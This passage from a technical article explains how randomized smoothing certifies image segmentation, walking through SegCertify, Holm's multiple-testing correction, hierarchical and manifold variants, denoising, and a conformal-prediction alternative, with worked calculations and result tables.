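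This network and hardware would be too slow to certify even one label per frame for a camera that records ten frames per second. A single pass takes longer than the tenth of a second between frames, and a unanimous vote at τ = 0.75 needs 25 passes even before any correction for the number of pixels.

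## How was smoothing extended from one label to a whole image?

The rest of the paper by Hashemi and colleagues fits poorly with their claim that the union bound keeps probabilistic verifiers generally limited to classification. The paragraph after the claim cites SegCertify, the smoothing method for segmentation that Fischer and colleagues published in 2021. In an appendix, Hashemi and colleagues compare SegCertify with their own method on Cityscapes and object that it leaves some pixels without a certificate. They do not describe its guarantee as too weak for large images.

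Massena and colleagues also observe that robustness research mostly concerns classification and that few efficient certification procedures exist for segmentation. This gives the claim some support as a description, but it doesn't establish whether the union bound is the cause. Fischer and colleagues began with two direct ways to apply smoothing to a mask, and both fail, though only one uses the union bound.

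### Two direct extensions

One approach treats the whole mask as a single class, so two masks that differ at even one pixel belong to different classes. The original method of Cohen and colleagues then applies unchanged. It runs one test at level α, so there are no separate risks to add up. With 19 labels and 2,097,152 pixels, the number of possible masks has about 2.7 million digits, but this is not an obstacle in itself because the method only has to find one mask that the network returns on most noisy copies.

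No single mask is likely to appear on a majority of the noisy copies. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and each keeps its usual label on 99% of the copies, independently of the others. All 100 keep their labels on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the copies, so the procedure abstains. If the pixels in a Cityscapes image were independent, each would have to keep its label on all but about one in three million copies for the mask to reach a bare majority. Real pixels tend to change together, which helps, but a mask can never be more stable than its least stable pixel. If a pixel on a kerb is labelled road on half of the copies and pavement on the other half, no mask can appear on more than half of them.

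The other approach is the simple method discussed earlier, which certifies each pixel separately and reports the smallest of the N radii as the radius of the mask. It abstains on the entire image if any pixel abstains. It runs N tests, so the union bound does apply here.

The radius of the whole mask is the smallest radius of any pixel, so one uncertain pixel can make it very small even if every pixel's share p is known exactly. Suppose every pixel but one has p = 0.99, which gives a radius of 2.33σ, and the remaining pixel has p = 0.51, which gives 0.025σ. At σ = 0.25, that one pixel reduces the mask's certified radius from 0.58 to 0.006. Taking more noisy copies or correcting the level for the number of tests would not change this.

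Fischer and colleagues call such a pixel a bad component and treat it as a separate challenge from multiple testing. Bad components would be a problem even without sampling, because the method demands one answer for the whole mask. Multiple testing is a problem because many shares are estimated by sampling, and it arises even if every pixel is stable. Street scenes contain many bad components. In their example, the ambiguous pixels lie where several classes meet, and any image with two objects in it has such a border.

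### How SegCertify works

SegCertify deals with bad components by letting each pixel abstain on its own, and with multiple testing by correcting the individual tests. It takes a trained network, an image, a noise level σ, a threshold τ of at least one half and a total error rate α, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on n₀ noisy copies of the image. At each pixel, take the most frequent class as a guess. Fischer and colleagues used only 10 copies for this in their image experiments.
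2. Run the network on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class at each pixel.
3. Turn each count into a p-value. This is the probability of getting at least that many votes if the class's true share were exactly τ.
4. Pass all N p-values to a correction that controls the family-wise error rate at α. The correction decides which pixels pass.
5. Abstain at every pixel that did not pass.
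6. Return the remaining labels together with a single radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

A wrong guess in step 1 cannot by itself produce a false certificate. At most one class can have a share above one half, so a wrongly guessed class has a share at or below τ. It will usually get too few votes in step 2, and the method will then abstain on that pixel.

Step 3 differs most from the original procedure. It tests each pixel against a fixed share instead of computing the largest share that the pixel's votes can prove. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a unanimous vote has a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹³, while 90 votes give 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 80 votes give about 0.15. Stable pixels therefore remain significant even after a severe correction.

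Fixing the threshold also discards some information. A pixel whose 100 votes all agree gets the same radius, 0.67σ, as one that barely passes. A corrected version of the original procedure could have given the unanimous pixel the 0.87σ calculated earlier. In return, the user chooses the radius beforehand, and no unstable pixel can reduce it.

### What the certificates guarantee

The theorem behind SegCertify concerns an idealised model that uses the exact share of every class. At each pixel, this model returns the most likely class if its share exceeds τ and abstains otherwise. According to the theorem, wherever the model returns a class, its output stays the same under every perturbation no longer than σΦ⁻¹(τ). A single perturbation affects all pixels at once, but the argument needs no extra step because each pixel's certificate already covers every perturbation within that radius.

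The proof supports slightly less than the theorem states. It applies the single-label result of Cohen and colleagues to each pixel, which shows that the majority class stays the same. But the idealised model abstains unless that class's share also stays above τ, which the proof does not establish. If τ = 0.75 and a pixel's share is 0.76, a perturbation half as long as the certified radius could reduce the share to 0.64. The majority class would be unchanged, but the model would abstain. At this threshold, only pixels with an original share above 0.91 are safe from such abstentions throughout the radius.

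As with a single label, an attacker may be able to force an abstention inside the certified radius, but not a different label. This could matter for a planner that treats unlabelled road as an obstacle. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem in its original form, without this qualification.

An accompanying proposition shows that, with probability at least 1 − α over the sampled noise, every label SegCertify assigns to a pixel matches the one the idealised model would assign. This guarantee covers all the certificates in the image at once and holds for any dependence between pixels.

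The proposition does not specify how many pixels must receive a certificate, so a procedure that abstained everywhere would satisfy it. SegCertify abstains on a pixel when its share is at or below τ, or when the share is above τ but there are too few votes to prove it. Only experiments can show how often each happens on real images.

### Holm's correction

For step 4, Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction to Bonferroni's. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with a series of levels that become easier to meet: α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on up to α. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its level. An example with five pixels and α = 0.05 shows the difference:

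| Step | p-value | Holm's level | Holm's result | Bonferroni's result (level 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Certify | Certify |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Certify | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Certify | Abstain |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Abstain and stop | Abstain |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | Abstain | Abstain |

Holm's correction certifies three pixels and Bonferroni's certifies one. The fifth p-value is below its own level, but the method never reaches it.

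Holm's first step is as strict as Bonferroni's correction. If the smallest p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.001, it would exceed the 0.01 threshold, and the method would stop immediately and abstain on all five pixels. The minimum sample sizes calculated earlier for Bonferroni's correction therefore also apply to Holm's.

Relaxing the levels still keeps the probability of any error at or below α. Suppose that N₀ of the N pixels have shares at or below τ, so that certifying any of them would be an error. Before the method certifies the first of these, it can have certified only the other N − N₀ pixels. At least N₀ pixels therefore remain, and the level is at most α/N₀. An error thus requires one of the N₀ pixels to have a p-value of α/N₀ or less. By the union bound over those pixels alone, the probability of this is at most α.

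SegCertify thus still relies on the union bound. Holm's correction makes the bound less conservative because stable pixels cannot produce false certificates and so need no share of α. The stable pixels are not known in advance, so each time a pixel passes its test, the method redistributes that pixel's share among the pixels that remain.

On a large image, Holm's correction improves little on Bonferroni's until most of the pixels have passed. Its level is only twice the Bonferroni level after half of the pixels have passed, and ten times after 90% have. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a Cityscapes pixel needs at least 98 votes to be certified under Bonferroni's correction. A pixel with 97 votes has a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is low enough for Holm's correction once about 77% of the pixels have passed. A pixel with 96 votes can pass only after 97% have, which would rarely happen in an image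 with many borders. In practice, Holm's correction therefore lowers the requirement from 98 votes to 97.

This agrees with the small gap in abstentions that Fischer and colleagues measured on Cityscapes. Certified accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points lower with Bonferroni's correction than with Holm's at any single image scale, and 1.25 points lower when the network combined several scales. In a full-scale run with heavy noise, where SegCertify abstained on 40% of the pixels, the two corrections gave almost identical results. Few images in that run would have had 77% of their pixels certified, the level at which Holm's correction starts to help.

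The same calculation from vote counts predicts a small gain from Holm's correction on Pascal Context, a benchmark of everyday photographs, but Fischer and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.01 percentage points. In one Cityscapes setting, Bonferroni's correction appeared to certify 0.02 percentage points more pixels than Holm's. This is impossible with the same votes, so the runs must have used different noise, and gaps of that size mean little. Holm's correction takes only about 0.1 seconds per image, so there is no practical reason to avoid it.

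### Tests on artificial data

Fischer and colleagues compared the direct extensions with SegCertify on artificial data, where they knew how stable each component was. They used 100 components, each with two possible classes. An artificial model labelled 99 of them incorrectly with probability γ and the remaining "bad" component incorrectly with probability 5γ. They increased γ from 0 to 0.1, used 100 copies in each batch and set α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75.

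Treating the whole output as one class failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. Under the exact binomial test, the same complete output must appear on at least 66 of the 100 copies. The expected share falls below 66% at about γ = 0.004, when each ordinary component is still correct on 99.6% of copies.

Certifying components separately and taking the smallest radius worked up to a higher γ, but failed once the bad component became too unstable. With Bonferroni's correction, that component needs 72 of the 100 votes to avoid abstaining, which becomes unlikely above γ = 0.056. Fischer and colleagues then increased both batches to 1,000 copies, which delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. By the same calculation, the breaking point moves to about γ = 0.086. At γ = 0.1 the bad component is correct exactly half of the time, so no sample is large enough to certify it.

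SegCertify could abstain on the bad component, so it kept certifying many others, but it certified fewer as γ increased. Fischer and colleagues attribute most of this loss to wrong guesses from the first batch, but the second batch is a much more likely cause. In their setting with two classes and γ = 0.1, a wrong guess at an ordinary component requires at least 50 errors in 100 copies, which has a probability below 10⁻²³. In the second batch, a component needs 93 votes to pass under Bonferroni's correction, and one with a true share of 90% gets that many only 21% of the time. With 1,000 copies in each batch, SegCertify certified nearly everything, which is consistent with either explanation.

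In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues increased the number of components to a million, with γ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and no bad component. As the number grew, both versions of SegCertify certified a smaller fraction of the components, and the advantage of Holm's correction over Bonferroni's increased. They list 1,000 copies for this experiment, but that sample size could not have produced the decline. A component with a 95% share would get about 950 votes, and even a test corrected for a million components needs fewer than 830.

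The decline does appear in a calculation with 100 copies, so the listed figure is probably an error. With 100 copies, Bonferroni's correction would certify 99.6% of the components when there are 100 components and 44% when there are a million. Holm's correction would certify about 62% of the million. The number of outputs has a large effect here because the sample is small and every component is only moderately stable. Multiplying the sample by ten removes the effect.

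### Results on street scenes and photographs

For the tests on real images, Fischer and colleagues trained HRNet, a segmentation network, on images with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) so that it would cope with noisy copies. They certified 100 images from Cityscapes and 100 from Pascal Context, which has 59 scored classes. They resized the Pascal Context images to 480 × 480 pixels. They also varied the scale at which the network processed each image. At half scale, for example, they halved the height and width, ran the network and enlarged the result. At every scale, the Cityscapes certificates covered the full 1024 × 2048 mask.

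The results include two quality measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly, and abstentions do not count as correct. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages over classes and images. A small class such as traffic signs counts as much as a large one such as road, so mIoU is usually much lower than accuracy.

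| Images and scale | Method | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, half | Ordinary network | None | 96% | 0.76 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Cityscapes, half | Noise-trained network | None | 89% | 0.51 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Cityscapes, half | SegCertify, σ = 0.25, n = 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 |
| Cityscapes, half | SegCertify, σ = 0.5, n = 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
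| Cityscapes, half | SegCertify, σ = 0.5, n = 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.49 | 16% | 229 |
| Cityscapes, full | SegCertify, σ = 0.25, n = 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Cityscapes, full | SegCertify, σ = 0.5, n = 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| Pascal Context, half | Ordinary network | None | 74% | 0.38 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Pascal Context, half | Noise-trained network | None | 47% | 0.13 | 0% | 0.1 |
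| Pascal Context, half | SegCertify, σ = 0.25, n = 100 | 0.17 | 48% | 0.16 | 9% | 16 |
| Pascal Context, half | SegCertify, σ = 0.5, n = 500 | 0.82 | 30% | 0.09 | 44% | 38 |

The runs with 100 copies used τ = 0.75, and those with 500 used τ = 0.95. Every SegCertify row has a joint guarantee for each image at α = 0.001.

Most of the accuracy lost on Cityscapes came from training with noise, not from the number of pixels. At half scale, this training reduced accuracy from 96% to 89% before any certification. Certifying the mask at a radius of 0.17 then lowered accuracy by one more percentage point, but raised mIoU from 0.51 to 0.54. Fischer and colleagues infer that abstentions mostly fall on pixels that the network would have mislabelled or that belong to classes the benchmark does not score.

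The certified radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.17 could change one colour value of one pixel by 43 of 255 brightness levels or, spread evenly over a Cityscapes image, change each value by less than a fiftieth of a level. However, ordinary networks can fail even under perturbations this small. Fischer and colleagues illustrate a successful attack with a perturbation of length 0.16 on a street scene, and SegCertify issued certificates for a radius of 0.169 on the same image.

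Increasing the noise extends the radius only if the network can still label the noisy copies accurately. At full scale, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 88% to 34%. At half scale, accuracy fell by only two points, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to a natural denoising effect of shrinking the image.

In the full-scale run with σ = 0.5, accuracy and abstention add up to 74%, so roughly a quarter of the pixels received a certificate for a wrong label. On Pascal Context at quarter scale, where the noise-trained network was right on only 33% of pixels, about half did. These certificates can still be valid, so a low abstention rate doesn't indicate a good mask unless accuracy is also high.

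SegCertify took 1,041 seconds per Cityscapes image when it combined several scales and 76 seconds when it used only half scale. Its accuracy was 88% in both cases.

### Does the union bound explain the limit to classification?

Because of the union bound, testing each pixel separately at a fixed level gives no useful joint guarantee for a large mask. But the union bound does not explain why voting on whole masks fails, or why a single unstable pixel can make the smallest radius useless. Once Fischer and colleagues allowed the method to abstain on individual pixels, a standard multiple-testing correction from 1979 was enough to certify outputs with two million pixels. Hashemi and colleagues' claim was therefore already four years out of date as an explanation of why verifiers stay limited to classification.

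Results on smaller outputs also count against it. Fischer and colleagues applied SegCertify to ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, where the task is to assign each of 2,048 points to a part such as a chair leg. These outputs are about a thousand times smaller than a Cityscapes mask, and the method used 1,000 copies instead of 100. Yet at the same noise level and threshold, it abstained on 32% of the points, compared with 6% to 11% of Cityscapes pixels, so the stability of the labels mattered far more here than their number. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, which changes its label. When the network also received the direction of the surface at each point, abstentions fell to 16%.

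Niazi and colleagues reported similar evidence in 2026, using SegCertify's procedure on photographs of faces with a standard network that had not been trained on noise. Certified accuracy was 94% at σ = 0.02, 90% at σ = 0.1 and 27% at σ = 0.5. The number of pixels, the sample size and the error rate were the same throughout, so the correction cannot explain the drop.

Niazi and colleagues list extensions of smoothing to object detection and to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Anani and colleagues certify such maps by treating them as a segmentation problem. They label each pixel by whether it is among the most important K%, then use SegCertify to test whether that label is stable. They applied this to 12 attribution methods and five image classifiers. For segmentation itself, *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*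 (2023) reports that removing noise from the copies before labelling them improved accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over earlier methods.

The correction can still make a large difference to certified accuracy when very few noisy copies are used. Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images at a radius of 0.17, choosing the best noise level for each number of passes through the network and counting abstentions as errors. Certified accuracy was 39% with 60 passes per image, at σ = 0.4, and 85% with 120 passes, at σ = 0.2. By the formula for unanimous votes, a certificate for this many pixels at this radius requires at least 95 copies at σ = 0.2 and 62 at σ = 0.3, so 120 passes were enough for σ = 0.2, but 60 were too few for either noise level. A single label would have needed only 32 copies at σ = 0.2. With 60 passes, the correction therefore forced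 the use of heavier noise, which probably caused most of the loss in accuracy.

Those extra passes added about three seconds to a runtime of one minute on an NVIDIA A100, a fast data-centre processor. Most of the minute must have gone to other work, and Massena and colleagues attribute a significant part of the overhead to the statistical calculations for each pixel. They conclude that smoothing methods are currently unusable in systems that need a prediction in less than a second. SegCertify has no faster procedure for prediction alone, so every new image requires a full run. Fischer and colleagues suggest using fewer copies and a larger α when speed matters, which means accepting more abstentions or a weaker guarantee.

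## How can fewer pixels be left without a certificate?

SegCertify abstains on a pixel when its predicted label varies too much across the noisy copies of the image, or when there are too few copies to establish that the labels agree. Adding copies helps only in the second case. Several later methods try to reduce abstentions, either by making the labels more consistent across copies or by certifying a weaker claim about each pixel. None changes the union bound or removes the need to correct for testing many pixels.

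### Divided votes and missing evidence

A Cityscapes pixel with a true share of 0.95 is far above a threshold of τ = 0.75, but with 100 copies it has only a 12% chance of getting the 98 votes that Bonferroni's correction requires. With 500 copies, it needs 432 votes and almost always gets them.

When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95 with 100 copies in their work on attribution maps, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for all 12 attribution methods. They conclude that a threshold this strict needs more samples. At τ = 0.95, a unanimous vote of 100 copies has a p-value of 0.006, which is too high for α = 0.001 even if the map had only one pixel. For their 224 × 224 maps, a unanimous vote would need 346 copies to certify a pixel.

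*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies road segmentation from a camera image and a depth image against attackers who change a limited number of pixels. It uses Holm's correction, which helps when evidence is missing, but no correction can certify a pixel whose votes are truly divided.

The Lipschitz networks of Massena and colleagues avoid the evidence problem because they calculate each pixel's radius from the gap between its two highest class scores, without any votes. But a pixel whose two highest scores are nearly equal still gets a radius close to zero.

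### A coarser label instead of none

Undecided pixels often waver between related classes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, examined pixels on which SegCertify abstained and found recurring sets such as grass, mountain and sky. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, gives such a pixel a broader label that covers the competing classes. It requires a hierarchy of classes, drawn up in advance. In the one for Cityscapes, the lowest level contains the 19 ordinary classes, bus belongs to vehicle, and vehicle belongs to dynamic obstacle. The method then works as follows:

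1. Run the network on a small first batch of noisy copies and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Take the class with the highest average as the guess, and measure its lead over the runner-up.
3. Choose a level of the hierarchy from this lead. On Cityscapes, a pixel with a lead above 0.25 keeps its ordinary class, and a smaller lead moves it to a coarser level.
4. Run the network on n fresh copies, translate each vote into a label at the pixel's level, and count the votes for the guess.
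5. Calculate a p-value as in SegCertify. Certify the pixel if this is at most α/N, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose the model labels a pixel car in 60 of 100 fresh copies, truck in 38 and building in two. SegCertify would abstain, since car has far fewer than 98 votes. If AdaptiveCertify has used the first batch to move the pixel up one level, it counts the car and truck votes together as 98 votes for vehicle and certifies that label. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), as before.

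AdaptiveCertify fixes the class and the level before it counts the votes, because Anani and colleagues reason that reusing the same samples would invalidate the test. This precaution is sound for the class but stricter than necessary for the level. The labels are nested, so every vote for car is also a vote for vehicle, and a coarser label never has fewer votes than a finer one. A variant could take its guess from the first batch, then consider that guess and the labels above it, and certify the finest one that receives 98 votes. It could make an error only if the coarsest unstable label also received 98 votes, which has probability at most α/N. With the same guess and votes, this variant would never abstain where AdaptiveCertify certifies, and its labels would never be coarser.

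Anani and colleagues compared the two methods on four sets of images. ACDC contains street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and COCO-Stuff has everyday photographs with 171 classes. These results use 100 copies and τ = 0.75:

| Images | Radius | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
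| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ACDC | 0.17 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ACDC | 0.34 | 26% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Pascal Context | 0.34 | 41% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.17 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.34 | 45% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Certified information gain is a measure that Anani and colleagues introduced because a method could certify every pixel by labelling them all "everything". A correct certificate for a label that covers G of the C ordinary classes scores

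1 − ln G / ln C,

and wrong labels and abstentions score zero. For SegCertify, which uses only ordinary classes, the average score equals certified accuracy. A label that covers two classes scores 0.76 on Cityscapes and 0.87 on COCO-Stuff.

By this measure, the coarser labels recover only a small part of the information lost to abstentions. On COCO-Stuff at the larger radius, AdaptiveCertify certified 13 percentage points more of the pixels, but information gain rose by only four points, so each additional certificate counted for about 0.3 of a correct ordinary label on average. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds in step 3 to maximise information gain on the first 100 test images and then reported results for the first 200. This choice does not affect the certificates' validity.

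The measure also doesn't account for which classes a label merges. One common confusion on Cityscapes is between building and person, which the hierarchy groups under obstacle. A car should avoid both, but the obstacle label doesn't show whether the object is a person, who might step into the road.

Pixels near the border between two objects are more likely to remain uncertified, but most abstentions occur elsewhere. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of border pixels and 5.1% of the others, and AdaptiveCertify lowered these rates to 13.7% and 3.7%. SegCertify's overall rate was 7.3%, which implies that border pixels make up about 15% of pixels and 40% of abstentions.

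### Removing the noise before segmentation

An earlier approach tried to make the votes agree by cleaning each noisy copy before the network labels it. In 2023, *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* did this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the segmentation network together count as the base model. The votes and the correction work exactly as in SegCertify.

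The experiments used a denoiser that its developers had trained on other photographs. They paired it with HRNet, the noise-trained network from the SegCertify experiments, and with a larger vision transformer trained only on clean images. On full-scale Cityscapes images, the certified accuracy and abstention rates were:

| Noise σ | SegCertify with HRNet | Denoising with HRNet | Denoising with the transformer |
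|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% correct, 11% abstained | 70% correct, 26% abstained | 77% correct, 24% abstained |
| 0.50 | 34% correct, 40% abstained | 55% correct, 41% abstained | 65% correct, 36% abstained |
| 1.00 | 6% correct, 31% abstained | 36% correct, 60% abstained | 47% correct, 53% abstained |

Denoising helped under heavy noise but made results worse at σ = 0.25. HRNet had been trained at that noise level, and the denoiser worked only on 256 × 256-pixel images, so it lost much of the detail in a street scene.

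The reported average improvement of 21 percentage points matches the average difference between the transformer results and SegCertify's over three noise levels on Cityscapes and Pascal Context. It therefore includes the effects of both denoising and a newer network. When both methods use HRNet, the average improvement is 9.5 points.

Denoising in one step worked better than denoising in many. At σ = 1.0, the transformer's certified accuracy on Cityscapes was 47% with a single step and 29% with the full sequence. Over many steps, the diffusion model starts to generate content that wasn't in the original image, and in one example a flower pot and a person who was reading disappeared.

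### Noise that follows the data

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, which Niazi and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses noise that resembles the differences between an image and its closest neighbours in a dataset. Ordinary smoothing uses independent noise, which produces grain unlike any real difference between two photographs.

For each image x, the method finds the 500 most similar images and calculates the main directions in which they differ. Each direction is a pattern of changes across the whole image, and its variance λ measures how much the 500 images differ along it. The method then draws random noise along these directions, with standard deviation σ√λ in each. On photographs of faces, this noise looks like changes to the smile, eyes, skin tone or hair.

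Dividing each direction by its √λ turns this back into ordinary smoothing with equal noise in every direction, so the usual theorem applies. In the original image space, the certified region consists of the images

z = x + UΛ^{1/2}v, with ‖v‖ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The columns of U are the directions, Λ contains their variances, and v is how far to move along each one. The region is an ellipsoid that extends σΦ⁻¹(τ)√λ along each direction. It has no thickness outside those directions, and 500 neighbours give at most 499 directions. The face images in the classification experiments have 150,528 colour values, so almost every possible perturbation, however small, lies outside the region.

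Niazi and colleagues tested segmentation on 100 images from CelebAMask-HQ, a set of face photographs with 19 classes such as hair, lips and eyebrows. They used 100 copies and τ = 0.75. At σ = 0.5, certified pixel accuracy was 84.27% with manifold noise and 26.87% with ordinary noise, both at a nominal radius of 0.337. The ordinary certificate covers every change to the pixel values with length up to 0.337, while the manifold certificate covers larger changes along some directions and none along others. In the classification experiments, the average λ was about 7, so the ellipsoid's longest axis reached at least 2.7 times as far as a ball with the same nominal radius. Neither guarantee implies the other, and only the ordinary one protects against an attacker who can alter pixels freely.

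The same σ also means very different amounts of noise. In the classification experiments at σ = 0.5, the typical length of the noise was 194 for the ordinary kind and 30 for the manifold kind. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with matched lengths, using a network that detects smiles:

| Noise at σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Ordinary, shortened to match the manifold noise | 80% |
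| Same length and directions as the manifold noise, equal variance in each direction | 89% |
| Manifold | 91% |

The smaller amount of noise accounts for 35 of the 46 points between the first and last rows. The direction of the noise also matters. At σ = 1.0, shortening the ordinary noise raised accuracy only from 45% to 47%, while manifold noise achieved 86%.

They report no matched comparison for segmentation. If the ratio of lengths is similar for segmentation, ordinary noise would need σ ≈ 0.08 to match the length of manifold noise at σ = 0.5. Their segmentation results for ordinary noise are 92.8% at σ = 0.05 and 90.5% at σ = 0.1, both above the 84.27% for manifold noise. The ranking could therefore reverse with matched lengths, although the certificate for ordinary noise would have a radius of only about 0.05.

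It is also unclear whether the segmentation results have a joint guarantee. The pseudocode in the appendix passes the manifold samples to SegCertify, whose published form corrects for the number of pixels. But Niazi and colleagues describe the test as a binomial test with confidence 1 − α, and they don't mention Holm's or Bonferroni's correction there or in the pseudocode. If they applied no correction, each certificate would hold only for its own pixel. With 100 copies and a 512 × 512 mask, Bonferroni's correction would raise the required number of votes from 89 to 97.

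The guarantee also holds only if the noise keeps the shape it had for the original image. A user who receives only an altered image would find different neighbours and therefore use different noise, which the certificate does not cover. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it uses the same noise for every image.

The second is that some of these changes ought to alter the mask. If a perturbation opens a mouth or lengthens the hair, the correct labels change too, and a certificate that the predicted labels stay the same may guarantee a mistake. Niazi and colleagues give the example of a lesion in an X-ray becoming slightly larger or smaller. A doctor might want the diagnosis to stay the same, but would want the outline of the lesion to change.

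The method also needs images for which pixel-by-pixel distance is a meaningful measure of similarity. Niazi and colleagues consider this measure more natural for normalised data such as CelebA than for raw photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

### When a low abstention rate is a bad sign

A network that labels every pixel "skin" would never be uncertain, so smoothing would certify the whole mask. The ordinary-noise results on CelebAMask-HQ come close to this. The share of wrong certificates in the table is what remains after subtracting correct certificates and abstentions from 100%:

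| Noise | σ | Abstained | Certified, correct | Certified, wrong | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 1.9% | 94.3% | 3.8% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 40.1% | 26.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 8.8% | 27.0% | 64.2% | 0.02 |
| Manifold | 0.50 | 13.8% | 84.3% | 1.9% | 0.57 |
| Manifold | 1.00 | 30.6% | 67.8% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

When σ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, abstention under ordinary noise fell from 40.1% to 8.8%, while mIoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The network had stopped responding to the image and gave the same wrong labels on almost every copy. Judged by abstention alone, ordinary noise at σ = 1.0 would look more than three times as good as manifold noise. The smile detector failed in the same way. With ordinary noise at σ = 0.2 or more, it answered "no smile" for every image, so it never abstained and was right on 45% of them.

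A lower abstention rate can accompany poor accuracy, and this is easier to miss in milder cases. On the bad-weather scenes of ACDC, raising σ from 0.33 to 0.5 lowered SegCertify's abstention rate from 27% to 26%, but mIoU fell from 0.17 to 0.04. In the denoising experiments at σ = 1.0, SegCertify abstained on 31% of pixels and the transformer method on 53%, but SegCertify labelled only 6% of pixels correctly.

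Certified attribution maps have no correct labels to compare with, which makes a high certified share harder to judge. Anani and colleagues therefore tested location by arranging four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measuring how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's photograph. Two gradient-based methods had the highest certified shares when applied to the last layer of convolutional networks, but they located the object no better than chance. Their maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every image, and the noise barely affected it. RISE and LRP best balanced certified share and location. RISE measures how the classifier's score changes when random parts of the image are hidden, and LRP traces the score back through the layers.

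## Can the whole output be tested with one score?

SegCertify and its successors test each pixel separately and then correct for the number of tests. The alternative is to combine all the errors into one number and test only that. Conformal prediction allows this because it places no condition on what a score measures. The usual choice is the largest error in the output. If that error is below a threshold, so is every other error, so a single test covers them all and no union bound is needed to add up separate risks.

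### The largest scaled error

Let eᵢ be the size of the error at output i, and let sᵢ be a typical error for that output. The maximum nonconformity score of an example is

S = max(e₁/s₁, e₂/s₂, …, e_N/s_N).

The user calculates S for each of the m calibration examples and takes the score at rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold q, just as for a single number. A new example has S ≤ q with probability at least 1 − ε, and whenever S ≤ q, all N limits eᵢ ≤ q·sᵢ hold together.

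The scales can vary between inputs. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) describes scores that divide each error by a local estimate of its scale, which gives wider intervals where predictions are harder. But the user has to choose the rule for calculating the scales without using the calibration examples. Otherwise those examples would influence their own scores, and a new example would no longer be exchangeable with them.

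Here is a made-up case with three outputs, nine calibration examples and ε = 0.2. The typical errors are 1 for output A, 2 for B and 10 for C.

| Example | Error A | Error B | Error C | Largest scaled error | Ranks of A, B, C | Largest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.1 | 5, 4, 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.4 | 7, 7, 4 | 7 |
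| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 24 | 2.4 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4, 6, 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 13 | 1.3 | 6, 5, 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 17 | 1.7 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.9 | 3, 1, 5 | 5 |

The required rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest of the largest scaled errors is 1.7. The limits are therefore 1.7 for A, 3.4 for B and 17 for C, and all three hold together for a new example with probability 80%. Separate thresholds at ε/3 would require rank 10, but there are only nine examples.

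The minimum number of calibration examples no longer depends on the number of outputs. At ε = 0.1, nine examples are enough for a full Cityscapes image, instead of 21 million.

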